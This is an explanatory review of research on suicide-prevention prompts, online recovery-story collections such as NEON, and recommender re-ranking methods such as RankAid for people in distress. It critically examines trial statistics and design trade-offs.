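*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a later smartphone tool built on a similar method. Users rated it fairly satisfactory and easy to use, but few of them used any crisis services.

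### Adding a short exercise

A referral is more useful if the person also feels able to act on it. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with people whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis and sent to Koko. Koko randomly gave some of them the number for the American crisis line, 988, and others a response that included a one-minute exercise.

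Ten minutes later, hopelessness had fallen by about a third of a standard deviation more in the exercise group than in the comparison group. The benefit is modest, and its confidence interval runs from almost nothing (0.03) to a fairly large effect (0.67). Still, this is rare evidence from a randomised trial that a help prompt can change how people feel.

The effect on use of services was much larger. In the exercise group, 78% of people reported using the resources they received, against 39% of those who got only the number. The percentages and test statistic imply counts of 71 of 91 and 34 of 88. The 39% is close to the control group's rate in the earlier Koko trial, which suggests that the comparison group was not unusual. But a doubling is surprisingly large for a one-minute exercise, and it again depends on what people reported to the service that had helped them. Morris was also an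 author of this study, so an independent team should try to repeat it.

For people who are distressed but not in crisis, the closest evidence to a test of Pinterest's exercises comes from Tumblr, a blogging and social network. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* (Dobias, Morris and Schleider, 2022) describes how the platform used more than 1,300 keywords to detect searches about mental health, including slang such as "sewer-slide" for suicide. People who made these searches saw links to helplines and got a message from Koko's chatbot. The chatbot asked about a recent bad experience, then pointed them to peer support, a crisis line or an exercise lasting five to eight minutes. Other people reached the chatbot through advertisements on Tumblr.

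One exercise helped people plan an activity that mattered to them, another taught them to see a stressful event differently, and a third dealt with self-harm. Over a year, people started the exercises 18,893 times and finished them 6,179 times. Many gave up when an exercise asked them to write something, so designers could probably raise completion by replacing some of the writing with choices to tap.

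Among people who finished the planning exercise, average hopelessness fell from 2.60 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 4. Among those who finished the exercise on self-harm, average self-hatred fell from 5.69 to 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their desire to stop hurting themselves increased somewhat.

Only a quarter of those who started the planning exercise finished it, and these gains exclude the rest, who may have left because it was not helping. If they gained nothing, the average fall in hopelessness among everyone who started was about 0.11 points instead of 0.44. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from a few minutes' distraction or from wanting to please the people who made the exercise.

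Longer versions have better evidence. Dobias and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 2,452 adolescents in which a 20- to 30-minute version of the planning exercise reduced depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive therapy control. In another trial, of 565 young people, a 30-minute version of the self-harm exercise reduced self-hatred immediately afterwards. These results make it more plausible that the short versions help, but cutting an exercise by three-quarters could remove whatever made it work.

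Some users explained why an exercise hadn't helped them. One said that planning activities is of little use to someone who is terminally ill or has just lost a loved one. Another said they hurt themselves because they were overwhelmed by events in their life, but the exercise was designed for self-harm caused by self-hatred. A prompt that offers several kinds of exercise, as Pinterest's did, gives people a better chance of finding one that fits.

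Many people who are offered help online won't open it. In *Recruitment of Participants and Delivery of Online Mental Health Resources*, a small randomised pilot study, researchers offered online support to depressed Tumblr users whose average age was about 17. Of the 11 who received the offer and completed the survey, only four opened any of the resources.

Koko has since expanded beyond Tumblr and also reaches young people through TikTok and Snapchat, according to its partner Closegap. The results of a trial on Koko can therefore now guide prompts that many people see.

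### Which features of a prompt have support

| Feature | Best evidence | Furthest outcome measured |
|---|---|---|
| A helpline notice alone | Inconclusive search logs | Later searches |
| Wording that matches the search | Advertisements that ran in different months | Clicks and use of a website |
| A page tailored to the person's age | Randomised comparison, no benefit | Use of a website |
| Asking about and answering common concerns | Randomised trial | Use of crisis services, by self-report |
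| A one-minute exercise with the referral | Small randomised trial | Hopelessness ten minutes later |
| Five- to eight-minute exercises | Scores before and after, without a comparison group | Hopelessness or self-hatred straight afterwards |

This evidence gives platforms good reason to do more than display a phone number. They can ask whether the person is likely to use the service, answer the most common fears about it, and add a very short exercise. Offering text or chat is also sensible, though no trial here compared it directly with a phone number. For milder searches, the prompt should probably not mention suicide.

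Several of Pinterest's choices remain untested. The separate, calmer design may help people concentrate, or it may make them feel that they have left the site they came for. Blocking results may protect people or push them elsewhere. People might be more willing to open an exercise if they knew that using it would not affect the advertisements they see, and a platform could easily test that.

It is hardest to measure whether a prompt prevents suicide attempts. Suppose 1% of the people who see a prompt would attempt suicide in the following month, and a better prompt would prevent one in ten of those attempts. A trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A large search engine could reach that many people, but it would also have to find out what happened to them, which an anonymous service cannot do. It could more easily ask volunteers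 about hopelessness and self-harm a few weeks later. None of the trials of short prompts described here measured how people felt more than ten minutes later.

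## Choosing supportive content and testing whether it helps

Pinterest's search page offered everyone the same few exercises, but a service that recommends supportive content for months needs a large and varied collection. Narrative Experiences Online (NEON), a research programme in England, built one from first-person accounts of recovery from mental health problems. It then ran two large trials to test whether access to these stories improved people's lives.

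### Who chooses, and by what rules

*Recorded Mental Health Recovery Narratives as a Resource* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team chose the stories. The collection had 348 stories when the trials opened and 659 by the end, in text, audio, video and pictures. Researchers judged each story against published criteria that they had first tested on 100 stories. They sent many doubtful cases to a steering group of two researchers and four people with personal or family experience of mental health problems. Lawyers advised on hate speech and on private information about other people. The chief investigator decided whether a story described harmful behaviour in enough detail to encourage imitation.

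Every story had to be told by the person who had lived it and include both adversity and some strength, success or survival. A story met the strength requirement if at least one rater saw strength in it. The team did not edit the stories, and storytellers could withdraw them or add a note about how their lives had changed. The right to withdraw would matter even more on a large platform, where a recommender can show thousands of strangers an old post about a painful time in someone's life.

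The activist group Recovery in the Bin objects to such collections, arguing that health services promote only the recovery stories they find acceptable, which can make other ways of recovering seem like failure. NEON's collection therefore allowed stories from people who recovered without professional help, or who reject the idea of recovery as mental health services use it.

Personal experience qualifies someone to describe their own recovery, but not to promise that a treatment will work for others. Curators can ask for different evidence depending on the claims in an item.

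| Claim | What a curator should check |
|---|---|
| "Running helped me through my depression" | The speaker's consent, and that the story contains no dangerous detail |
| "This breathing exercise reduces anxiety" | Trials of the exercise in roughly the form shown |
| "You can stop taking your medication" | Clinical evidence and a clinician's approval, and even then it is unsuitable as general advice |
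| "These five signs mean you have ADHD" | Clinical evidence that the signs distinguish people with the condition from people without it |
| "People who use this collection feel better" | A trial of the collection itself |

Expert review is useful but doesn't replace evidence that content helps people. The mental health app Ginger had six certified coaches label 170 exercises, videos and readings with the feelings and problems each could help with (Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues, 2023, *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care*). Such labels help match a meditation to an anxious person, but they don't show that the meditation makes anxious people calmer.

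### Warnings and exclusions

Before using NEON, people could set its recommender to leave out whole formats, such as video, and stories with any of five themes: abuse or sexual violence, loss of life, self-harm including eating disorders, violence, and discrimination. They could also hide a single story while reading it.

Two people independently checked each story for the five themes. If either thought a warning was necessary, readers saw one and had to choose to continue. Every page also had two buttons. "Get me out of here" opened a neutral website, and "I'm upset" led to helplines, calming exercises and a reminder of what the reader had earlier said helps them when they are distressed.

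The team found little research on content warnings, and the findings conflicted, but it used warnings anyway on the principle of doing no harm. That is reasonable for a measure that adds only one click for the reader, but a platform shouldn't assume that a warning makes a harmful video safe to recommend. Exclusions suit a feed better because they work before a video starts playing, but they need to be fairly specific. NEON put self-harm and eating disorders under one theme, so someone recovering from anorexia who wanted to avoid stories about cutting would also have lost the stories about eating disorders.

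### Content that only looks supportive

In their TikTok audit, Jamie and colleagues found that the most common kinds of potentially harmful video included relentless cheerfulness and encouragement to self-diagnose, both of which can easily be mistaken for support.

Before the trials, the NEON team picked 30 stories that were as varied as possible. It showed 40 people using mental health services typically seven stories each, chosen at random from the 30, and asked how hopeful each story made them feel. The average was only 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 was neutral. Two stories raised hope in everyone who saw them. Slade and colleagues report that the other 28 raised it in some people and lowered it in others.

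Interviews with 77 people suggested that someone else's achievements can be inspiring, but can also make a person feel inadequate if the same recovery seems impossible for them. People may also feel disconnected from a storyteller who seems to have suffered less than they have. NEON therefore kept some stories in which struggle dominates, which very distressed people may find easier to relate to. A collection of only uplifting stories would probably be least helpful to the people in most distress.

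Self-diagnosis videos pose a different problem. Someone who makes a video listing the signs of a disorder has never met the viewers it describes, and some of those signs, such as poor concentration, are common among healthy people. But recognising oneself in a video may also lead a person to seek an assessment. Professional diagnosis is not a perfect standard either, since misdiagnosis is widespread, as Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues (2024) note in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of online recorded recovery narratives*, their report on the first NEON trial. A sensible compromise is to keep such videos available in search but recommend only those that a clinician has checked and that explain how to get assessed.

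### The two NEON trials

Both trials gave half the participants immediate access to the collection and made the other half wait a year. Everyone continued any care they were already receiving. The first trial randomised 739 adults who reported experiencing psychosis in the previous five years. A second paper by Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, with the same main title, reports on the other trial, which involved 1,023 adults with other mental health problems, mostly depression and anxiety.

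The psychosis trial's main outcome was quality of life after 52 weeks, measured as the average of 12 answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The trial used 0.25 as the smallest clinically important difference, equal to answering three of the 12 questions one step higher.

| | Psychosis | Other mental health problems |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 739 | 1,023 |
| Difference in quality of life at 52 weeks | 0.07 | 0.13 |
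| 95% confidence interval | −0.07 to 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Difference as a share of 0.25 | 28% | 52% |
| No quality-of-life score at 52 weeks | 24% | 54% with access, 36% without |
| Median number of stories requested, among those who opened any | 4 | 3 |

In the psychosis trial, access made no clear difference to quality of life or any other outcome. The confidence interval ends at 0.21, which is good evidence against an average benefit as large as 0.25. Average quality of life rose from 3.7 to 4.13 in the group with access, but it also rose, to 4.07, among the people still waiting. Without this comparison group, the improvement in the group with access could have been mistaken for a clinically important benefit.

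The second trial found a small, barely statistically significant benefit. People with access also scored 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale of meaning in life. Slade and colleagues conclude that the collection is effective and that health services should offer it across the population. They also estimate that it costs £12,526 for each extra year of healthy life, well below the £20,000 threshold used by the National Health Service in England. The equivalent cost in the psychosis trial was £110,501.

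This conclusion is too confident, mainly because so many people did not complete the final questionnaire. The researchers estimated the missing scores from the data they had. The benefit was no longer statistically significant if, among people with access to the stories, those who didn't answer had a quality of life more than 1% lower than those who did. People who are doing badly may well be less likely to fill in a questionnaire. The waiting group got access to the stories by answering, which may be why fewer of their scores were missing.

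The timing is also a little odd, because there was no clear difference after one week or 12 weeks, even though most people used the collection only briefly. The median time between first and last use was 16 minutes among everyone who opened it in this trial, including people from the waiting group. A single story could prompt someone to seek treatment that helps them months later. But the researchers expected stories to work largely by giving people hope, and hope at 52 weeks was not clearly higher in either trial.

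The estimates for people with depression and people with psychosis differ by only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that recovery stories help only people with depression. Their average, weighted towards the more precise estimate, is a benefit of roughly 0.10, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.20. That average is below 0.25 even if the missing data caused no bias.

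Slade and colleagues suggest that the psychosis trial may have underestimated the benefit of reading recovery stories. Of the 370 people offered access, 66 never opened a story. Some participants had signed up for the £20 vouchers, and 43% of the waiting group found recovery stories elsewhere. These are good reasons to think so, but a platform that offered such a collection would also have users who ignored it or had already seen similar stories. The trial's result is therefore the more realistic guide to how much offering the stories would help.

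The collection appears to have been fairly safe, though the researchers monitored only serious harms. In the second trial, one story caused substantial distress to a participant, who stopped using the collection. Across both trials, people reported more hope in about half of the ratings they gave straight after a story, and less hope in about one in ten.

### Access, recommendations and hope

Everyone with access first saw a story that had raised hope in earlier testing. After that, they could request a matched story from the recommender or a random one, browse by category, or return to a story they had saved or rated highly. The recommender supplied 44% of the stories requested in the psychosis trial and 37% in the other trial.

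Both trials described in *Statistical analysis plans for two randomised controlled trials* compared the whole service with usual care, so they cannot show whether any benefit came from the opening story, browsing or the recommender. Comparing recommended stories with random ones wouldn't isolate the recommender's effect either, because people chose which button to press. To test the recommender, researchers would have to give everyone the collection and secretly randomise whether the "Match me to a story" button returned a matched story or a random one.

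A later analysis of the psychosis trial looked more encouraging. People who had rated at least one story as leaving them "much more hopeful" scored 0.34 points higher on quality of life than the waiting group (95% CI 0.12 to 0.56) and had less distress. This does not establish that a better recommender, one that found everyone a hopeful story, would produce a clinically important benefit.

But this analysis compares a selected part of one group with the whole of the other. Suppose the stories had no effect, and a quarter of the people in each group were already starting to recover. Over the year, these people gain 0.7 points and everyone else gains 0.3, so each group gains 0.4 on average. If the recovering people are also the ones who find stories hopeful, they will gain 0.3 points more than the waiting group even though the stories did nothing. The researchers rightly treat their result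 as a hypothesis to test. When they compared everyone who had opened a story with the waiting group, they found no significant difference.

### Predicting which story will help

*The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* (Slade, Rennick-Egglestone and colleagues, 2024) examines how well NEON's recommender predicted people's ratings. The recommender combined three algorithms. One compared stories with those a person had rated highly, using features such as the storyteller's characteristics and the story's turning points. The other two used patterns in how different people had rated the same stories. Each algorithm listed the ten stories with the highest predicted ratings, and the person saw the top story from the three lists.

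The researchers hid a quarter of the ratings, trained each algorithm on the rest and measured how far its predictions were from the hidden ratings. People had rated each story's effect on their hope as −1 (less hopeful), 0 (no change), 1 (a bit more hopeful) or 2 (much more hopeful). The best algorithm's predictions were off by about 0.65 points on average in both trials.

That means little without a baseline. Readers can use the published ratings to calculate how well a system would do if it guessed the same value for every person and story.

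| Average error in predicting hope | Psychosis | Other mental health problems |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the same value | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Matching similar stories | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Best algorithm using patterns in people's ratings | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In the psychosis trial, the best algorithm reduced the error by about a tenth. In the other trial, the reduction was only about 2%, and matching similar stories was less accurate than always guessing "no change". The recommender could therefore predict very little about which story would give a particular person hope.

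The algorithms had few ratings to learn from. More than 40% of the stories had none, so the algorithms could not recommend them, and the rest had a median of two or three. A large platform would collect far more, but the error levelled off after about 2,000 ratings, so more data of the same kind might not help much. People's reactions may depend on things that a profile doesn't record, such as what happened to them that morning.

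The researchers also measured how many of the recommended stories were relevant, but they counted "no change" as relevant. About 90% of all ratings met that standard, so it is not a useful test of whether a story helps. The evaluation also didn't measure whether people who followed the recommendations were better off later, and even a perfect prediction of hope straight after reading would not predict quality of life a year later.

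### Content recommendations in the Ginger app

Ginger, which people could use through their employer or health plan, offered text-based coaching, therapy and a library of more than 200 short items. If someone had recently had a conversation of more than 15 messages with a coach, software compared the important messages with descriptions of the items and recommended the closest matches. Otherwise, Ginger based its recommendations on the person's sign-up answers about how they felt and which parts of life this affected. If those answers were only "something else", it recommended random items.

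Chaturvedi and colleagues, who worked for the company that owned the app, analysed data from 14,018 users over 68 days in 2021. They measured how often people finished the items they opened.

| Source of the item | Opened | Finished | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to a coaching conversation | 2,364 | 1,108 | 46.9% |
| Matched to sign-up answers | 4,067 | 1,712 | 42.1% |
| Random | 1,440 | 534 | 37.1% |
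| Sent by a coach in the chat | 7,313 | 2,698 | 36.9% |

The researchers report that conversation-based recommendations had completion rates 11.4% and 26.1% higher than the other two methods. These are relative differences, and the absolute gaps are about five and ten percentage points. The researchers warn that the comparison cannot show what caused the difference, because Ginger did not assign the methods at random. People who have just had a long talk with a coach may be more motivated to finish an exercise, regardless of how it was chosen.

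The last row is another reason for caution. If completion measures how well an item suits a person, trained coaches who had talked to their clients chose no better than chance. More likely, completion depends heavily on where an item appears and who sees it. The researchers suspect that people found it awkward to scroll back through a chat to find their homework.

In a separate test, coaches judged whether recommendations suited 110 past conversations. At every conversation length, they judged more of the matched recommendations relevant than random ones. In conversations of more than 40 messages, for example, they judged 75% of the matched items relevant, against 56% of the random ones. None of the differences at particular lengths was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the correction was strict. The algorithm probably picks more relevant items than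 random selection does, but nobody measured whether they made people feel better.

In *Pursuing clarity of purpose and generalizable research practices for mental health apps*, Hyllested Pedersen (2025) criticises the field's tendency to assume that more engagement is beneficial. Completing an exercise is a better sign of benefit than clicking on it, but a recommender that maximised completion could, like one that maximises watch time, improve its metric without helping users. Ginger's items typically took two to ten minutes, so the easiest way to raise the completion rate might be to recommend the shortest ones.

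### Stories of coping with suicidal thoughts

Stories about suicide can do harm. After media reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rise by 8% to 18% over the following month or two. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after a novel by Goethe. Stories about people who get through a suicidal crisis can have the opposite, protective effect, called the Papageno effect. It takes its name from a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him that he has another option.

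*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined data from randomised trials of such stories. The comparison groups saw similar material unrelated to suicide. The main analysis covered six trials and 633 people with some vulnerability to suicide, 90% of whom completed a follow-up. Suicidal thoughts were 0.22 standard deviations lower among those who saw a story of hope and recovery (95% CI 0.04 to 0.39). The stories had no clear effect on people's attitudes to seeking help or their intention to seek it.

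This is better evidence of benefit than either NEON trial provides, but the follow-ups were much shorter, at no more than four weeks, and these trials measured suicidal thoughts rather than attempts. The researchers also decided to focus the main analysis on vulnerable people only after registering their plan, though with good reason, since these are the people prevention has to reach.

The trials tested only accounts of suicidal thoughts without a fatal or near-fatal attempt, so they don't justify recommending a vivid account of surviving such an attempt. Descriptions of suicide methods are especially dangerous. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) notes that stories containing them can increase suicides. First-person accounts seem a better choice than general prevention messages, because research has linked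 them more clearly to fewer suicidal thoughts, according to *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*.

Suitable stories may be scarce. In *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India*, researchers showed young people articles written specially to convey hope. One man said he had read only about people who killed themselves, never about people who overcame suicidal thoughts. A platform may therefore have to commission stories as well as select them. For *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) filmed young adults who had overcome suicidal crises. In a small pilot, they asked recently suicidal people whether the films were acceptable and appropriate, but without a comparison group they could not tell whether the films worked.

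The experiment closest to a real feed is *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), which tested posts about hope, healing and recovery by an influencer who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The Medical University of Vienna's *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that the protective effect extends to posts on Instagram and similar platforms. The experiment tested the posts, and a recommender would still have to choose suitable ones and show them to the right people.

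A platform could test this by adding a vetted story to the recommendations of a random half of consenting adults and asking everyone about suicidal thoughts a few weeks later. If everyone watched the story and it worked as well as those in the earlier trials, the trial would need about 330 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If only one person in five watched it, the average effect would be a fifth as large, and the trial would need more than 8,000 people in each group.

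## Re-ranking the feed of a person in distress

Re-ranking can change a person's whole feed by moving risky items down and supportive ones up, whereas adding one recovery story leaves the rest of the feed as it was. *First, do no harm*, published in May 2026, proposes RankAid, a method that makes these changes larger the more vulnerable the person seems.

### The RankAid formula

RankAid takes the ordinary recommender's estimate of how likely the person is to engage with each item, which it calls relevance, adjusts it, and sorts the items by the result:

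score = max(0, relevance − α × vulnerability × risk + β × vulnerability × therapeutic value)

Vulnerability measures the person's state, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis). Risk measures how dangerous an item might be, and therapeutic value measures how much it might calm or comfort someone, both also on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform chooses the weights α and β. The "max" keeps a score from falling below zero. When vulnerability is 0, neither adjustment applies and the person gets the ordinary ranking.

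Suppose a person at vulnerability 1 could see either of two invented items.

| | Relevance | Risk | Therapeutic value | Score if α = β = 0.2 | Score if α = β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.76 | 0.90 − 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.69 |
| Item B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 − 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.74 | 0.60 − 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.81 |

With weights of 0.2, the risky item, A, still ranks first even when the person's vulnerability is at its maximum. At that level, item B moves ahead once the weights pass about 0.21. With weights of 0.3, item B ranks first only if vulnerability is above about 0.71, so a system that wrongly estimated this person's vulnerability at 0.6 would leave item A on top.

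The formula can lower an item's score by at most α and raise it by at most β. If both weights are 0.2, a risky item whose relevance is more than 0.4 above a supportive item's will always rank higher. This is a serious weakness because the items with the highest relevance are the ones the person is most likely to watch, and for someone absorbed in self-harm videos those may be the most dangerous. The formula also reorders items without removing any, so if every candidate is risky, the feed will be too. A platform would still need a separate rule to exclude the worst material.

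RankAid also gives each item a single risk score for everyone. *SafeScreen* (2026), a paper on choosing videos for people such as trauma survivors and people with dementia, points out that a video that calms one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. In *SafeCRS*, Hao and Xu (2026) instead trained a conversational recommender to respect individual sensitivities such as phobias or a history of self-harm. It cut violations by up to 96.5% on a benchmark they built themselves. A feed could likewise use a different risk score for each pair of person and item, but the platform would have to know much more about each person's past.

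### A simulation with films

No public dataset combines viewing histories with diagnoses, so the researchers tested RankAid on MovieLens 1M, a standard collection of film ratings. They asked a language model, Qwen 3.5, to play an expert clinical psychologist and rate each film's risk and therapeutic value from its title, genres and synopsis. It labelled 18% of the 3,882 films harmful, 34% neutral and 48% therapeutic, including *Toy Story* and *Jumanji*. The researchers then raised the vulnerability of every simulated user from 0 to 1, with both weights at 0.2.

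The accuracy measure was normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when the films a person rated highly are near the top of the ranking. Each film adds its rating divided by log₂(position + 1), so a film rated 5 adds 5 in first place and 2.5 in third. The score is the sum divided by the sum for the best possible order, so its maximum is 1.

| Vulnerability | Harmful films in the top ten | Therapeutic films in the top ten | NDCG |
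|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

Accuracy fell by about a third, which the paper calls slight. Most of that loss had occurred by the time vulnerability reached 0.56. Beyond that point there were no harmful films left to remove, so the only benefit of the remaining loss was a few more therapeutic films. It is hard to judge whether a third is slight, because the accuracy measure, NDCG, compares the ranking with the tastes of ordinary film-goers. Someone in a crisis might not miss their usual films, or might find nothing they want and open another app.

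The number of harmful films fell to zero, but the same language model supplied both the risk scores that pushed films down and the labels that the researchers used to count the harmful films that remained. The simulation therefore shows that the re-ranking arithmetic works, but not that the films were dangerous or that their replacements would help. The film collection also made the task easy. At full vulnerability, the average harmful film lost 0.12 points and the average therapeutic film gained 0.10, and nearly half the collection was therapeutic. If a person has watched self-harm videos for a month, their feed may have far fewer supportive candidates, and the score adjustments may have to overcome much larger gaps in relevance.

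RankAid has so far changed only what a simulated system shows, and no distressed person took part in the study. The researchers assumed that each user's vulnerability was already known, so the results don't account for errors in detecting distress. They also don't report having clinicians check the film labels. The therapeutic labels are especially doubtful, since even carefully chosen recovery stories lowered some people's hope.

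### Steering people with anorexia towards harmless accounts

A recommender can also suggest accounts to follow, which may affect a user for longer than a single video because a followed account keeps appearing in the feed. *Enhancing contact recommendation in social platforms through mental health awareness* (Ramírez-Cifuentes, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for Spanish-speaking Twitter users with anorexia. It applies only to people in the "contemplation" stage, who recognise they have a problem but are not yet committed to change. The researchers chose this stage because such people may be open to help.

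To see what Twitter itself suggested, the researchers created 20 accounts that each followed 50 others, in the same mix of harmful and harmless accounts that people in this stage followed. About 74% of Twitter's suggestions were harmful, and only 1% were pro-recovery accounts, such as those of treatment centres.

The new system first filters the candidates to favour harmless accounts, then ranks them:

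score = harmlessness × average of (similarity of interests, similarity of network)

Harmlessness is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an account is safe. The system also reserves a fixed share of places for pro-recovery accounts. Multiplying by harmlessness has a stronger effect than RankAid's subtraction. If harmlessness were 1 minus risk, item A in the worked case would score 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and item B would score 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the safer item would rank higher by a wide margin without any weights to tune.

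The researchers compared this system with ordinary matching by interests for 20 real Twitter users. They could not ask these people to take part, so three annotators judged which of the top 20 suggestions each person would follow.

| Top 20 suggestions | Matching by interests | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless accounts | 14% | 69% |
| Accounts the person would follow (precision) | 58% | 41% |
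| Harmful accounts followed, on average | 11 | 3.4 |
| Harmless accounts followed, on average | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The last two rows, calculated from the researchers' published rates, show that precision fell entirely because people would follow fewer harmful accounts. They would follow more harmless ones. The researchers describe the lower precision as a trade-off, but a lower accuracy score can be a sign that a design is working.

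Someone who kept scrolling would lose much of the protection, because the pro-recovery accounts filled the top places and then ran out. Only 5% of the first five suggestions were harmful, compared with 31% of the first 20.

In a second test, 22 people in the last stages of treatment said which accounts they would have followed during the contemplation stage. They chose 20% of the new system's 15 suggestions and 17% of those from ordinary matching. This is encouraging, but people near the end of treatment may overestimate how willing they once were to follow a recovery centre. Neither test measured whether anyone's eating or mood improved.

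### Demoting harmful posts for everyone

A platform can avoid guessing who is vulnerable by demoting harmful posts in every feed. Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, showed a language model two posts at a time and asked which was more harmful, or whether neither was. A post gained a point each time the model picked it, and the system put the posts with the fewest points first.

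The main test used text from YouTube videos, arranged in random sequences of 20. When two of the 20 were harmful, the first harmful video appeared in about sixth place on average before re-ranking. Re-ranking by GPT-3.5, with a few examples of harmful content in its instructions, moved it to about twelfth. Re-ranking by scores from OpenAI's moderation tool moved it only to about ninth.

The paper also reports that the harmless share of the first five videos rose from 70.5% to 90.5%. This can't be right, since a random order with two harmful videos in 20 would already average 90%. The figures fit the share of harmful videos ranked below fifth. On that reading, the average number of harmful videos in the first five fell from about 0.6 to 0.2, which is still a clear improvement.

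Comparing every pair of 20 posts in both orders takes 380 comparisons, whereas RankAid needs only one set of labels per item. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, did nearly as well as GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 did worse than the moderation tool. These models are old, so newer ones would probably judge better. The system also read only text, and much of what makes a video harmful may be in the images.

The study covered six categories of harm, including clickbait and misinformation, and self-injury and the promotion of eating disorders were only part of one category. The test therefore gives little information about how well the method would recognise posts that could hurt a distressed person. Oak and colleagues also warn that the models' biases could push down minority views. Demoting posts for everyone protects people whose distress a platform would miss, but it makes such mistakes more harmful.

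### Why a penalty can fail when preferences change

A risk score describes an item, but not what the person may want after watching it. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, built a mathematical model in which this makes a penalty useless. The platform in the model never recommends harmful items. At each step, the person either clicks on a recommendation or finds something on their own, and only the second choice can lead to harm:

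P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × q

Here q is the probability that something the person finds on their own is harmful. The platform picks the ranking that maximises P(click) − λ × P(harm), where λ is the size of the penalty.

If the person's tastes never change, q is constant, and whatever raises clicks also lowers harm. The best ranking is then the ordinary engagement ranking, whatever the value of the penalty λ.

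Now suppose that each choice shifts a person's tastes towards what they chose, so that q depends on the recommendations. For example, the platform could recommend either workout videos or gardening videos to someone recovering from an eating disorder. Both are harmless, but the workouts resemble extreme exercise videos that the person could find elsewhere. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity the click probabilities stay the same.

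| | Workouts | Gardening |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Harm if tastes stay fixed (q = 0.10) | 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.019 | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020 |
| q after some weeks of these videos | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Harm after tastes change | 0.19 × 0.50 = 0.095 | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 |

A platform that assumes users' tastes don't change will recommend the workouts over gardening, because they seem safer and more likely to get clicks. Increasing the penalty for harm only widens the workouts' advantage. After a few weeks, however, harm is more than 20 times as likely as it would have been with gardening.

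Updating the ranking as tastes change does not solve the problem. Chee and colleagues prove that a platform that repeatedly re-ranks for the person's current tastes can end up arbitrarily far from the best result, because the penalty has no effect in any round. The gap is in the platform's overall score, which falls without limit as λ grows, even though the probability of harm can never exceed 1.

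They propose choosing the ranking according to where the person's tastes will eventually settle. They tested this on film ratings with simulated changes in taste, counting films with severe violence, frightening scenes or similar content as harmful. For science fiction, the probability of choosing a harmful film fell from 0.054 with a ranking based on the person's original tastes to 0.037, and the probability of a click rose from 0.749 to 0.812. For fantasy, planning ahead this way did no better than repeated updating.

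*First, do no harm* cites this work as showing that fixed penalties can increase long-term harm. The theorem shows only that the penalty changes nothing and that the harm comes from the engagement ranking that remains. It also doesn't apply directly to RankAid, which can change a feed because it demotes risky items on the platform itself. But RankAid would probably give an ordinary workout video a low risk score, so it would not protect the person in the example.

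The model also leaves out the possibility that the person puts down the phone. A click on a harmless recommendation therefore always counts as safer than no click, which is a poor assumption about someone scrolling at 3 a.m. instead of sleeping.

Some evidence supports the assumption that people look elsewhere. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment on a large Indian video platform that replaced the personalised feed with random posts for about 2 million users. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts than users with the ordinary feed, but spent 35% less time on the platform. Those who had previously seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other apps. The study concerned hatred of minorities, and a random feed is much cruder than re-ranking. Still, a platform that measured only its own feed could report a fall in harmful viewing even if some of that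 viewing had moved to another app.

Boosting well-meant content can also backfire. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a randomised experiment on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

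Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. When these people watched the reminders, it learned to show them more celebrity content. RankAid could have a similar effect. If someone watches boosted videos about coping with depression, the underlying recommender may raise the relevance of all videos about depression and keep it raised after the person's vulnerability returns to 0. Platforms can reduce this risk by excluding responses to boosted items from the recommender's training data.

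### Disclosure, opt-outs and when to stop

People are unlikely to notice re-ranking unless the platform tells them, because no post visibly disappears. The notice should describe the feed rather than the person, as in "You're seeing fewer posts about self-harm. Change this." A notice that says "You seem to be depressed" reveals a guess about the person's mental health to anyone who can see the screen. None of the three papers on re-ranking tested how people respond to such a notice.

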